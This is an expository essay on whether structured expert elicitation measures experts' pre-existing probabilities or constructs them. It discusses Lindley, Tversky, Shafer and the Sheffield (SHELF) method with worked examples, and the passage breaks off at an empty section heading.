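# Whether structured expert elicitation discovers or builds probabilities

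## What does an expert elicitation produce, and what would it mean to discover or build a probability?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to express what they know about an uncertain event or quantity as probabilities. Structured expert elicitation follows a documented procedure with fixed steps, usually led by a facilitator who asks the questions and manages any discussion but offers no judgement on the subject. Nuclear regulators, dam engineers, food-safety agencies and health economists use the resulting probabilities in risk models when no data set supplies the numbers they need. Researchers disagree about whether elicitation discovers these probabilities or builds them. The expert may have held the degree of belief all along, or may have formed it during the exercise from knowledge that was not yet in the form of a probability.

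### Why analysts ask experts at all

Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, discuss an underground repository for high-level waste. A safety assessment might need the probability of an earthquake above magnitude six within 10,000 years. The direct record of earthquakes in such a place is far too sparse to yield one, and enough new data will never arrive in time. Seismologists still know a good deal about the region, but some people would refuse to use that knowledge because it is subjective. Winkler and colleagues answer them with the statistician Leonard Savage's jibe about people who would take away the sand and build on the void. Refusing to use the seismologists' knowledge doesn't produce anything firmer to use instead.

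The gap is often smaller. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians estimated the long-term survival of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after a new cell therapy. The clinicians had a survival curve, but it came from a study too short to show long-term survival. In *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, Brown and Aspinall (2004) asked British dam specialists 63 questions about internal erosion, in which seeping water carries away the inside of an earth dam. One question was how long a dam takes to fail after someone detects a concentrated leak.

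Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say expert judgement should be used only where other data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little chance of collecting more. Expert judgement doesn't add observations. Winkler and colleagues describe the expert's role as pulling together conflicting interpretations of existing information. This leaves open whether the resulting probability is new, since people can reach a new conclusion from old information.

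### From a credence to a distribution

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it.

A credence, or degree of belief, differs from a frequency. If a thumbtack lands point up 420 times in 1,000 throws, 0.42 is a fact about the throws, whatever anyone believes. Most questions that go to experts have no such record of repeated trials. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, imagine a timber company that wants to know the average yield of a species it has never planted. Yields elsewhere are a guide, but the company's land has its own latitude, altitude and geology, and it isn't a random draw from a population of sites. An expert's probability that the average will exceed 45 cubic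 metres per tree can therefore only be a degree of belief.

A standard method defines such a number through choices. A meteorologist chooses between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 50 red and 50 white balls is red. If she prefers the urn, her probability of rain is below 0.5. The interviewer then changes the mix of balls until she no longer cares which bet she gets, and the share of red balls is her probability of rain. The method always produces a number if she keeps answering, but it can't show whether her point of indifference existed before the questioning began.

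When the unknown is a quantity, one probability isn't enough, so analysts usually ask for quantiles. A quantile is a value that the quantity falls below with a stated probability. The median is the 50% quantile, and the quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles. An engineer might be asked how many hours an old clay-cored dam would take to fail after someone spots a leak. If she gives a median of 40, she thinks failure is as likely to take more than 40 hours as less. If she also puts the quartiles at 20 and 80, she judges four ranges to be equally likely: under 20 hours, 20 to 40, 40 to 80, and over 80.

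Three numbers don't make a full distribution. The analyst fits a curve through or near them, and curves that nearly agree in the middle can differ a lot at the ends. Here are two that an analyst might try on the engineer's answers, a lognormal and an exponential:

| Quantile | Lognormal curve | Exponential curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours | 17 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
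| 75% | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| 95% | 217 hours | 173 hours |

The top row matters most for anyone planning an evacuation, and the engineer gave no answer about it. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) reports a real example from a workshop he facilitated on long-term illness among people in the UK aged 85 and over. The fitted curve for the percentage change in the illness rate by 2035 gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%. O'Hagan pointed this out, and the experts judged the approximation good enough. So even an expert with a definite credence about the middle of the range may end up with tails that came from the choice of curve.

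### Calibration and aggregation

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, the true value should fall between a well-calibrated expert's 5% and 95% quantiles 90% of the time.

Calibration varies widely. Among the studies that Winkler and colleagues review, one covered 17,514 rain forecasts by professionals in Chicago and found nearly perfect calibration. People answering general-knowledge questions did much worse: when they gave an answer a probability of 1, it was right only 72% to 83% of the time. Ten space-systems experts gave 80 ranges between their 5% and 95% quantiles, and 35 of those ranges missed the true value, compared with the eight or so expected under good calibration. Weather forecasters have a repetitive task,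 plenty of data, prompt feedback and rewards for doing well, while a dam engineer asked about failure times has almost none of these.

Calibration compares the probabilities people state with what happens, not with any credence they held before being asked. An expert can faithfully report a long-held credence that is badly wrong, or form an excellent probability ten minutes after first hearing the question. A good calibration record is a reason to use someone's probabilities, but it is weak evidence about whether the elicitation discovered or built them.

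Analysts usually consult several experts but want a single distribution. Mathematical aggregation combines the experts' separate probabilities by a formula, often a plain average. If one engineer gives a dam a 10% chance of failing within a day and another gives it 50%, the average is 30%, which neither believes. Behavioural aggregation has the experts discuss the question and agree on one set of probabilities. Discussion lets each expert find out why the others disagree, but it also lets a senior or forceful expert sway the group, and O'Hagan warns that seeking consensus can itself make a group overconfident.

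Hanea and colleagues single out three established procedures, which together have had more than a hundred commissioned applications. The Sheffield method uses behavioural aggregation and depends heavily on an experienced facilitator. It asks the group to agree on what a rational impartial observer who had seen their judgements and heard their arguments might reasonably believe. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts talk to one another but has each of them answer individually. The analyst then combines the answers by formula, so the experts don't have to agree. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed at Delft, tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. It gives more weight to those who do well and doesn't require the experts to discuss their answers.

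### Three things an elicitation might aim at

An expert elicitation could target the expert's prior credence, which is the degree of belief, if any, she held before anyone invited her to take part. It could target her considered judgement, which is the view she reaches after reviewing the evidence. Or it could target a distribution for a group, or for an imagined observer of the group, which need not match any member's belief.

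Suppose the engineer's median a week before the invitation was 100 hours. At the workshop she reads case histories in which several dams failed overnight, and she gives a median of 40. The panel argues for an hour and agrees that an impartial observer's median would be 55. Forty is an honest, informed statement of what she now thinks, and 55 may be a fair summary of the panel's views, but neither is close to what she believed before the invitation.

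She might instead have thought, a week before the invitation, only that such dams can fail quickly once they start to leak. Within wide limits, no number of hours would have seemed a better midpoint than any other. Her answer of 40 hours would be no worse as a considered judgement, but it would be neither an accurate nor an inaccurate report of a prior credence, because she would have had no such credence.

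On the measurement view, the expert has a credence before the question, and elicitation reports it with some error. On the construction view, the probability forms during the elicitation, from knowledge that was not yet a probability. The engineer who moved from 100 hours to 40 fits the measurement view if the case histories had already shifted her belief before the facilitator asked for a number. The engineer with no midpoint is typical on the construction view. Both would fill in the form identically, as would a third engineer whose estimate had been 40 hours for years. Soares and colleagues call the beliefs that elicitation should describe "inherently unobservable", and a belief from before the invitation is even harder to check, because the preparation may have changed it.

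Some standard advice makes sense only if elicitation isn't meant to recover the credences experts already had. Winkler and colleagues recommend a study period of several days to several months between hearing the questions and answering them, during which experts can ask for more data and reports. This helps experts reach a considered judgement, but it would be a very poor way to preserve what they thought at the start.

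The dam study shows how hard it can be to tell the cases apart in practice. In the first workshop, the answers to some questions fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Brown and Aspinall report that most of the clustering had gone after a second workshop, which had a longer technical discussion and two academics added to the panel. The discussion may have changed the experts' beliefs, which is the obvious explanation, or it may have clarified what the questions meant, in which case the later answers might be closer to beliefs the experts had held throughout. The second explanation is plausible because Brown and Aspinall realised afterwards that their phrase "vertical puddle clay core" had combined three separate features of a dam. The change of panel also makes the result harder to interpret.

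For a group distribution, O'Hagan raises a further question, "Whose probability distribution is this?" An average produced by formula is not any individual's belief. In the Sheffield method, the distribution belongs to an impartial observer, but this observer is fictional and the experts still disagree afterwards. A combined distribution therefore can't be anyone's prior credence except by coincidence, though the individual judgements that went into it might be.

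### Whether the event has a true probability

Whether the event itself has an objective, "true" probability is a separate question. Winkler and colleagues argue that events of the kind they study have none. Each individual has a probability for the event, they write, but "there is no such thing as the probability". They ask what could determine the true probability of a serious accident at a nuclear plant in the coming year, when the causes might include a worker turning the wrong dial, a nearby earthquake or an amateur pilot crashing into the building. They agree with the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who declared that probability does not exist, meaning objective probability.

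In that remark, Winkler and colleagues deny that the plant has a true probability but assume that each person already has a credence. These claims need different support, because a true probability would be a fact about the plant and its surroundings, while a pre-existing credence would be a fact about the expert's mind. Someone can reject true probabilities and accept pre-existing credences, as Winkler and colleagues do, or reject both.

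An expert may also have no credence about a definite fact. Some exact proportion of the old clay-cored dams in Britain that have sprung a serious leak failed within a day, and a complete archive would give the figure. The engineer may have had no degree of belief about that proportion until an analyst asked her for one.

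## Do the people who design elicitations think a probability is there to be found?

The designers disagree, and some have taken both sides. In 1978 the psychologist Amos Tversky helped write a leading account of elicitation as measurement. Five years later he helped write the fullest statement of the opposing view, that people build their probabilities in response to questions. The statisticians behind the Sheffield method have treated an expert's distribution as an unknown for the analyst to estimate, but they have also written that it forms only when the expert is questioned. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "the expert's probability" can mean a belief she holds now or one she would reach with help.

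### A true probability plus error

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, start from the practical problem that people's stated probabilities are often incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability. When one of the three estimated the probabilities of another's possible causes of death, they added up to 0.95 instead of 1. They compare the analyst's problem with a surveyor's. Measured angles and distances never quite fit together, so a surveyor adjusts them until they obey plane geometry. An analyst can adjust stated probabilities in the same way until they are coherent.

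Lindley and colleagues assume that the expert "has, in some sense, a set of coherent probabilities", which the elicitation distorts. In its simplest form, their model is q = π + error, where π is the expert's true coherent probability and q is the one she states. The analyst sees only q and infers π from it.

Suppose an expert gives an event a probability of 0.30 and its negation 0.60, which add up to 0.90 instead of 1. A probability of 0.60 against the event implies 0.40 for it, so she has in effect given two readings of the same probability, 0.30 and 0.40. If the errors in her two answers are independent and of the same typical size, the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.35, which leaves 0.65 for the negation. The midpoint is the value of π that minimises (0.30 − π)² + (0.60 − (1 − π))², and it has half the error variance of either reading. Lindley and colleagues work through the reverse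 case, with 0.6 for the event and 0.3 against, and get 0.65 and 0.35.

The method works for any number of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case. If their estimated probabilities add up to less than 1, it raises each by an equal share of the shortfall. One person's estimates for five ways he might die added up to 0.83, so each goes up by 0.17/5, or 0.034. If he is surer of some estimates than others, the analyst can weight them so that the less certain ones change more.

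Answers to other questions can help too. In another of their examples, someone gives a probability of 0.7 to a major American energy crisis within ten years. He also gives 0.5 if effective new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, and he thinks its arrival is as likely as not, which implies 0.65. If the errors in his answers are independent, the implied figure has half the error variance of the direct one, because it averages two answers, and so gets twice the weight. The combined estimate is (0.70 + 2 × 0.65)/3, or about 0.67, and it is three times as precise as the original 0.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is only one and a half times as precise. Some correlation is likely, since one person is answering every question with much the same considerations in mind.

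This arithmetic works whether or not there was anything to measure. If the expert had no view and said 0.30 and 0.60 because they sounded cautious, the formula would still return 0.35, with half the variance. So a successful reconciliation is no evidence that π existed. A surveyor can settle such doubts by going back with a better instrument, because the hill is still there. Lindley and colleagues concede that the analyst can't do this, since people remember their earlier answers and a second reading isn't independent of the first.

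The people who design elicitations have a better argument for the measurement view, which comes from the theory of weighing. A stone has a weight, though no number is written on it. Physicists get the number from comparisons on a pan balance, and the scale works because adding the same object to both pans never reverses the result. Degrees of belief can have the same structure. If someone thinks A more probable than B, and C can't happen with either, then she should also think "A or C" more probable than "B or C". Given this and a few other axioms, a numerical scale of probability follows from her comparisons alone.

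This makes the measurement view much easier to believe, because the dam engineer only needs enough settled dispositions to judge one thing more likely than another, not a number like 0.3 already in her head. Most experts surely have some dispositions of this kind. An engineer who orders the reservoir lowered tonight rather than in the morning is acting on a belief about how fast the dam might fail. It is less clear that her dispositions are precise enough to fix a number. She may be sure that failure within a day is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 5% red balls, and less likely than drawing one from an urn with 70%, but have no settled answer for most of the percentages in between.

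Lindley and colleagues put "true" in quotation marks when they describe π, and they call their model of the person an idealization. They defend the assumption of coherence by appealing to what people can do in a more reflective mood, perhaps with pencil and paper. On that reading, π is what the expert would believe after working through what she knows, a considered judgement that she may never have held before the elicitation.

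They also describe how an outside investigator can treat the stated numbers as evidence about the event, much as a doctor treats a test result. In their example, the investigator starts at even odds, and the expert then gives a probability of 0.6 that the event will happen and 0.3 that it won't. His own probability rises to 0.77, well above the reconciled 0.65, because he thinks this expert is much more likely to give those answers when the event is going to happen. Their derivation uses π, but they note that he can skip it and judge directly how her statements relate to events. Someone who thinks experts build their probabilities on the spot could easily use this version.

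### Estimating the expert's whole distribution

Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan applied the idea of an unknown behind the answers to whole distributions, in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations* (2007). Instead of fitting one standard curve to the expert's quantiles, they treat her density as an unknown function. (The density is the curve whose area over any range gives the probability of that range.)

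The analyst begins with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves. It favours smooth curves that roughly resemble a standard bell shape but allows departures from it. The analyst then treats each of the expert's answers as data. If the expert gives a median of 40 hours, the analyst concentrates on curves with half their area below 40. This gives a best estimate of the expert's density, with a margin of uncertainty around it.

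With Oakley and O'Hagan's method, the analyst would no longer have to choose between the lognormal and exponential curves for the dam engineer's answers. The method makes explicit his uncertainty about the region where she gave no answer. It can also allow for imprecise answers. An expert who says 0.25 might have said 0.2 with equal conviction, so the curves needn't fit her statements exactly.

This improves on either view because it stops the analyst from presenting his choice of curve as the expert's opinion. But the model still treats her density as a single definite thing that he is uncertain about. If the engineer has never thought about the 5% quantile, it isn't obvious what the margin surrounds, because she has no answer yet for him to be uncertain about. At best, it describes the range of answers she might give if he asked.

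### The construction view

As early as 1967, in *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis*, Robert Winkler denied that the person answering the questions has a true prior distribution ready for the statistician to collect. A prior distribution is the probability distribution a Bayesian analysis starts from before the new data come in. In his view, she has information, but it is hard to put into numbers without careful thought, and the questions help her turn it into a distribution. He accepted that different techniques may produce different distributions, since the way of asking can affect how she sees the problem. The 1992 nuclear report he wrote with Hora and Baca describes each individual as having a probability, which suggests that he either changed his mind or found the older way of talking hard to give up.

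Winkler's remark leaves open what a probability judgement is, if it isn't a report. Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, answers that it is a comparison. To give an event a probability of 0.3 is to judge that one's evidence supports it about as strongly as knowing that a game of chance produces it 30% of the time would. The person is placing her evidence on a scale of standard examples, without claiming that chance governs the event or that her evidence resembles a game in any other respect. Shafer adds that the attempt may fail, because some evidence doesn't match any point on the scale well. A report of an existing belief can't fail in this way, though it can be inaccurate.

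Shafer also holds that people can choose among scales, which matters for the expert who said 0.30 and 0.60. He developed the theory of belief functions, a rival to ordinary probability whose standard examples are messages of uncertain meaning. Suppose a message has a 30% chance of meaning that the event will happen, a 60% chance of meaning that it won't, and a 10% chance of meaning nothing. The degrees of belief are then 0.30 and 0.60, and the remaining 0.10 supports neither side. Lindley and colleagues would correct these figures as incoherent, although an expert using belief functions would have made no mistake. If the facilitator had asked for ordinary probabilities, the expert's answers would still need correcting, but the example shows that whether they are errors depends on a choice of scale she may never have made.

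Shafer and Tversky (1983), in *Weighing Evidence*, state the construction view most fully. They don't think people arrive with "well-structured beliefs hidden in their psyche", waiting to be elicited. They allow that people bring some beliefs already formed, but say that a successful process of judgement gives those beliefs more structure and tends to make the earlier, looser ones obsolete.

Their example is a 1,650-yard swimming race. Curt, a steady swimmer in his final year, reaches 1,000 yards in 9:25, about half a minute faster than his previous best pace. His only rival is seven seconds behind. A spectator who knows Curt might break up the question of whether he will win by asking how likely he is to keep up the pace, slow down or collapse, and how likely he is to win in each case. Suppose, using invented figures, that the spectator gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.7,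 0.2 and 0.1, and gives Curt a 0.95 chance of winning if he keeps up the pace and a 0.5 chance otherwise. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82.

Suppose the spectator's first hunch was 0.6. On the measurement model, 0.6 and 0.82 are two readings of one belief, and the analyst takes a weighted average. Shafer and Tversky would compare the reasoning behind each figure. If the breakdown uses what the spectator knows and the hunch doesn't, they would discard the hunch.

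Shafer and Tversky (1985), in *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, borrow the surveying analogy from Lindley and colleagues. Lindley and colleagues are interested in how a surveyor reconciles measurements that disagree, whereas Shafer and Tversky are interested in how she decides which lengths and angles to measure. Some questions are easier to answer well than others. For example, to estimate American egg production, most people would do better to guess how many eggs the average person eats than how many the average hen lays. Shafer and Tversky add that one can often test a surveying design on land whose dimensions are known, while a design for probability judgements may have no such test. They conclude that people must scrutinise the result as they would an argument, which raises the question of what makes one constructed probability better than another.

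The 1985 paper also criticises defining probability through bets. Offering someone a choice between a bet on rain and a bet on an urn encourages her to look inward for a preference, when she should be looking at the evidence about the weather. A gambler bets on a team because he thinks it will win, and he doesn't normally discover what he thinks by watching himself bet. Shafer and Tversky accept betting as one way to locate evidence on the scale, but they don't insist that a betting rate existed in the mind before deliberation. An advocate of measurement can fairly reply that a belief may exist before the bet that reveals it, as the gambler's seems to. But his belief that his team will probably win is much less precise than a numerical probability.

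### Evidence from preferences

Experiments on people's preferences did much to inspire the construction view. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes a well-known one in which people chose between an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and a 1/9 chance of winning $40, then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one study, 71% chose the safer bet, yet 67% put a higher price on the riskier one. If each person had a settled ranking of the two bets, choosing and pricing should both have revealed it. Tversky's explanation is that people give the size of the prize more weight when naming a price, because prices and prizes are both in dollars.

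These results violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same answer. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks how preferences can be defined if different procedures order the options differently, and "in what sense do they exist?" In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had already considered what this means for surveys that ask people what a clean river or a forest is worth to them. They compared the analyst to an architect, who helps people build a defensible statement of value, rather than to an archaeologist, who uncovers one that is already there.

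Applying the constructive view of preferences to probabilities takes further argument, because evidence and later events bear on whether a dam will fail, while nothing outside a person settles how much she values a forest. Tversky explicitly extends the view to beliefs, and one experiment he describes is closer to elicitation. People predicted the 1987 market value of 12 large companies from their 1986 market value and their rank by profits. Those who answered in dollars gave the 1986 value, which was also in dollars, twice as much weight as those who answered with a rank. The form of the answer therefore changed how people used the evidence even when they were predicting a fact. However, the participants gave single estimates, and they had no reason to hold any view about those companies beforehand.

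Baruch Fischhoff took a middle position in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). At one extreme, people have a ready answer to almost any question about what they value, and at the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out everything else when asked. Between these, in his account, are people with partial perspectives, who hold stable views about some aspects of a question but haven't combined them.

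The same could be true of technical beliefs. The engineer with no midpoint might still have been convinced for years that an old dam with a serious leak will take more than ten minutes but less than a year to fail. The same session would then discover her outer limits and construct her median. This seems like common sense about most experts, and Shafer and Tversky come close to it when they concede that people bring some beliefs with them.

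### Are O'Hagan and Oakley consistent?

O'Hagan and Oakley have endorsed claims that seem to support both the view that elicitation discovers probabilities and the view that it builds them. In *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and they apply a Bayesian method to quantify the imprecision in what experts say. Their 2007 method estimates the expert's density. Between the two, they published the Sheffield team's book with six co-authors. O'Hagan and colleagues say there that probabilities are "not pre-formed numbers just waiting to be expressed". People form them "on the fly" in response to questions, and the answers are likely to depend heavily on context.

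The book's examples fit this description. In one, a medical expert has to judge how likely a new asthma drug is to raise a standard measure of lung function by at least 100 millilitres on average. She may know that six out of seven existing drugs are claimed to do so. She would start from about 0.86 and adjust for how far the new drug resembles the others. The account doesn't require her to have held the final figure before someone asked. The book does talk of capturing the expert's knowledge, but it says the purpose of elicitation is to construct a distribution that properly represents that knowledge. This is the construction view, since the distribution is built from knowledge the expert already has. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, similarly describe elicitation as transforming domain knowledge into well-defined prior distributions.

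Someone can consistently hold that probability is the right way to represent uncertainty and that most uncertainty is not in that form when the facilitator arrives. The first is a claim about the form a person's uncertainty ought to take, which is a matter of logic rather than of what is already in her head.

The 2007 method is harder to reconcile with the book. It requires a density for the analyst to be uncertain about, and if the book is right, the expert had none before the elicitation. The natural repair is to define her density as the one she would reach if the facilitator could keep asking careful questions indefinitely. The margin of uncertainty then covers answers she hasn't yet given. This makes the positions consistent, but only if different sequences of careful questions would lead her to roughly the same density. If her answers depend as heavily on context as the book suggests,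 asking the questions in a different order could lead her to a different one. The analyst's margin from one session would then be too narrow, because it would leave out the differences between sessions. Experiments can address whether that matters much in practice.

### Four tests

The two views imply different results in four kinds of experiment. Both are flexible, so it is worth deciding beforehand how much can be attributed to error under the measurement view, because an error term that can be any size and depend on anything would fit every result.

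An experimenter may know what people believed before an elicitation because she recorded that belief or taught it to them. If elicitation is measurement, their answers should cluster around the earlier belief. Random scatter is compatible with measurement, and so is a steady bias, since a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy still measures weight. Answers that bear little relation to the earlier belief, or a bias that changes unpredictably from one question to the next, would be hard to reconcile with the measurement view. Close agreement would show that elicitation can report a belief when there is one, but not that experts have such beliefs about questions they have never considered.

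If two equivalent ways of asking lead one expert to 0.30 and 0.40, the gap could easily be random error. If an experimenter randomly assigns several hundred people to the two methods and the group averages differ by 0.10, random error can't explain the difference, because random errors largely cancel out in a large group. Someone who holds the measurement view can still blame one of the methods, provided there is independent evidence that it is faulty. For instance, Tversky reports that people prefer to bet on subjects they feel they know about, even when they judge the chances to be the same. Bets would therefore overstate their confidence in those subjects, and an analyst could correct for it. Without such evidence, calling one answer true and the other distorted is arbitrary. Procedure invariance, where equivalent methods give the same answer, wouldn't refute construction, since two methods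 that take an expert through the same evidence might lead her to build the same number.

**Whether changes during the procedure reflect new information.** Lindley and colleagues assume that the expert's information stays fixed while she answers. When it doesn't, a change of any size is consistent with the measurement view. The engineer who moved from 100 hours to 40 after reading case histories may have reported accurately both times. Without new information, small changes can be explained as error, and so can larger ones if the expert had misread the question. Large, systematic shifts would be much harder to explain if only the order of the questions had changed. Reflection is the difficult case, because an expert can learn nothing new but work out what her knowledge implies. On the measurement view, she must be correcting an earlier misreport of what she "really" believed, whereas on the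 construction view she has formed a better belief. To use this test, an experimenter has to control what the experts learn, including one another's estimates, since a respected colleague's number is itself information.

The view that elicitation measures existing beliefs can explain much of the disagreement between independent panels, because different people may hold different beliefs. Disagreement is a better test when experts are assigned to panels at random. Suppose individual experts' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.20, and an organiser randomly divides a large pool of them into panels of eight. The panels' average initial probabilities should then have a standard deviation of about 0.20/√8, or 0.07. If their final probabilities are spread much more widely than that, something in the panels' discussions produced the extra spread. Close agreement is also ambiguous, because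 the experts may have arrived with the same belief or built the same number from the same briefing document.

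## What happens to an expert's judgement in the Sheffield method?

In the Sheffield method, experts have many chances to form or change a judgement before anyone settles on a final distribution. The method, in full the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), is a package of documents, record forms and software developed by O'Hagan and Oakley. According to SHELF's reading list, their early thinking came from the research project behind *Uncertain Judgements*, the book in which they and their co-authors said that people form probabilities in response to questions. In *SHELF*, O'Hagan dates the first version to 2008 and version 4 to June 2019. Version 4 is still the main package, though Oakley updated the software in April 2026.

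*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* illustrates the method with a workshop on long-term physical illness, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over. O'Hagan ran the workshop in one day in July 2014, for a project advising the UK government on the demand for health services in 2035. The five experts were a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, a National Health Service officer, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist. O'Hagan changed some details to make his points clearer, so the numbers are better evidence of how the method works than of what these five people believed.

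### Before anyone gives a number

The organisers start to influence the answers when they choose the experts. O'Hagan advises them to find four to eight people who will listen to one another. Someone who holds opinions too firmly may do better to send written judgements than to attend. That makes sense for a method that ends in agreement, but it also keeps out some of the people most likely to already have a definite credence.

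The organisers then compile the evidence into a dossier. The experts read a draft, add anything that is missing and go through it again at the workshop. O'Hagan wants to stop them from relying too heavily on whatever comes easily to mind, such as their own recent studies. If an expert already knows the evidence, the dossier may only help her report a belief she holds. If some of it is new to her, it can change her credence or give her one for the first time.

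Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) adapt SHELF in *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* to estimate how many patients will still be alive years after a clinical trial ends. They want the dossier to reduce differences between experts caused by unequal background information, which it can do only by changing what some of them think. They would also prefer to exclude experts who have already seen statistical models' long-range predictions, because those predictions might anchor their answers too strongly.

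The experts are then trained in what subjective probabilities and quartiles are and which biases to watch for, and they answer a practice question. For this question, Oakley and colleagues recommend using real survival data cut off at an early date, then showing the experts what happened afterwards. Much of this training only teaches experts to express what they already think. But an expert who sees the true value fall far outside her practice range will probably give wider ranges for the rest of the day. She may have been that unsure all along without knowing how to say so, or the practice question may have lowered her confidence.

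The experts must also agree on exactly what the question means. This mainly helps with reporting, since two people with the same belief will give different numbers if they read the question differently. The choice of quantity can also change what the experts have to judge. The project needed the number of long-term conditions among people aged 85 and over in 2035, which O'Hagan broke into the rate per thousand people in 2012, the size of the age group in 2035, and the percentage change in the rate from 2012 to 2035. Good data existed for the first two, so the experts had to judge only the percentage change. Shafer and Tversky recommend this kind of design, but it can turn a familiar subject into an unfamiliar question. An epidemiologist might have had a firm opinion about whether the very old would be sicker in 2035 without ever having thought of it as a percentage change in conditions per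 thousand.

The experts turned to this question at 2.15 in the afternoon, after a morning of training, practice and reviewing the dossier. SHELF has no step for recording experts' credences before this preparation, so there are none to compare with their first answers. An organiser could easily get them by asking for rough estimates in the letter of invitation.

### The private judgements

Each expert first privately writes down a lower and an upper limit for the quantity. The facilitator then asks her to imagine someone reporting that the true value lies just outside those limits. She should widen her range unless she would think the report was probably wrong.

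The measurement view is most plausible here. Most experts can tell at once that some values are absurd, and they could probably have done so the week before. But in O'Hagan's version, the facilitator then finds the lowest and highest limits anyone has given and asks all the experts whether their own ranges are wide enough, so they learn something about their colleagues' views before giving a median. Oakley and colleagues avoid this by having each expert complete all her judgements before anyone shares any.

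After setting her lower and upper limits, the expert gives her median. O'Hagan points out that the only numbers she has in mind are those two limits, and their effects on her answer should roughly cancel out. But Oakley and colleagues concede that experts "are likely to find it difficult to propose a unique value". At this stage they ask only for a value where the expert can't easily say whether the quantity is more likely to be above or below it, and a range of values may pass that test. They describe an expert who gives 10% as her median for the proportion of patients who survive and struggles to explain why she didn't say 13%.

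Oakley and colleagues call small differences of this kind noise. That is the right word if the expert has an exact median that she reports imprecisely, but not if, like the dam engineer, she had no midpoint until someone asked for one. Oakley (2026), in *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, describes an expert's answers as points on "his or her cumulative distribution function", the curve that gives the probability that the quantity falls below each value. That wording suggests the expert already has such a curve.

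She then divides each half of her range into two equally likely parts, which gives the quartiles. Some facilitators ask instead for tertiles, which divide the whole range into three equally likely parts. As a check, the facilitator offers an imaginary prize for naming the quarter that contains the true value. If she clearly prefers one quarter, she should move the boundaries. This check can catch quartiles that misreport her judgement, but it can also lead an expert with no settled quartiles to a set she is happy with.

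Oakley and colleagues also want experts to know that a quartile usually lies closer to the median than to the outer limit. This is sound advice, since the limit is at the extreme of what an expert finds plausible. But it also describes the shape of her distribution, so an expert with no idea where to put her lower quartile could use it to produce one. SHELF has a more visual option in which experts stack counters in bins. O'Hagan recommends against it, partly because experts are tempted to arrange the counters into a nice shape and partly because his classroom experiments suggest that the choice of categories can shift the answers.

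When the experts gave their limits, they were probably drawing on beliefs they already had. But O'Hagan fits the curve to the median and quartiles, and uses the limits only if he wants a curve with fixed ends. The limits therefore hardly affect the curve, even though they are the answers the experts are most likely to have had beforehand.

The five experts in the illness workshop gave widely different private answers, even though they had all seen the same dossier that morning. If the dossier and training alone had produced the numbers, the answers should have been closer together, so the experts must have brought something of their own. They could have arrived with different credences, but they could equally have arrived with different knowledge from their careers and each worked out a number from it that afternoon.

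### When the experts see one another's answers

The facilitator now shows everyone's answers to the group. In the protocol that Oakley and colleagues describe, experts may revise their own figures before the main debate, and they might do so for any of four reasons:

- the expert misunderstood the task;
- an earlier discussion of what could raise or lower death rates changed her mind;
- a check showed that her answers conflict with something else she believes;
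- she saw what her colleagues had written.

Only the first of these is clearly a better report of a belief the expert already had. Oakley and colleagues use the upper limit to explain the last. When the expert set her limit, she imagined a report of a higher value and dismissed it as a mistake. It is harder to dismiss a colleague who has just called that value plausible. If she had long believed in her limit, the colleague's opinion is new evidence and she has reasonably updated, but if she settled on the limit ten minutes ago, she had little belief to update.

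One of their checks shows how an expert's judgements can conflict. The facilitator works out what percentage of patients would survive if the risk of death among those still alive stayed constant, and in an invented example gets a 95% interval of 6% to 21%. One expert has given 30% as her upper limit, which makes sense only if she thinks the risk might fall. If she says it can't, she has to revise one of the two judgements. The 30% may have been a slip. But if she had never connected the two, she now has to decide which to give up, and the limit she ends up with is at least partly new.

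SHELF's *Eliciting a Distribution for an Extrapolated Survival Proportion*, a draft record form for these workshops, has separate entries for the original and revised judgements. A reader of a completed form could see how much each expert's judgement changed, but not necessarily why.

In the discussion that follows, the facilitator focuses on large disagreements. Oakley and colleagues count a disagreement as significant if, for example, one expert's upper quartile is above another's upper limit. This means the first expert gives a probability of at least 0.25 to values that the second has ruled out. The facilitator asks the second to defend the limit and invites the others to reply. The limit may depend on an assumption that the expert abandons during the discussion. O'Hagan considers this exchange of knowledge the main benefit of having experts meet, so changing their beliefs is part of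 the purpose. He also warns facilitators not to treat an argument as twice as good because two people make it. Some discussions run for hours, but the one in 2014 was fairly short.

### The observer's probabilities

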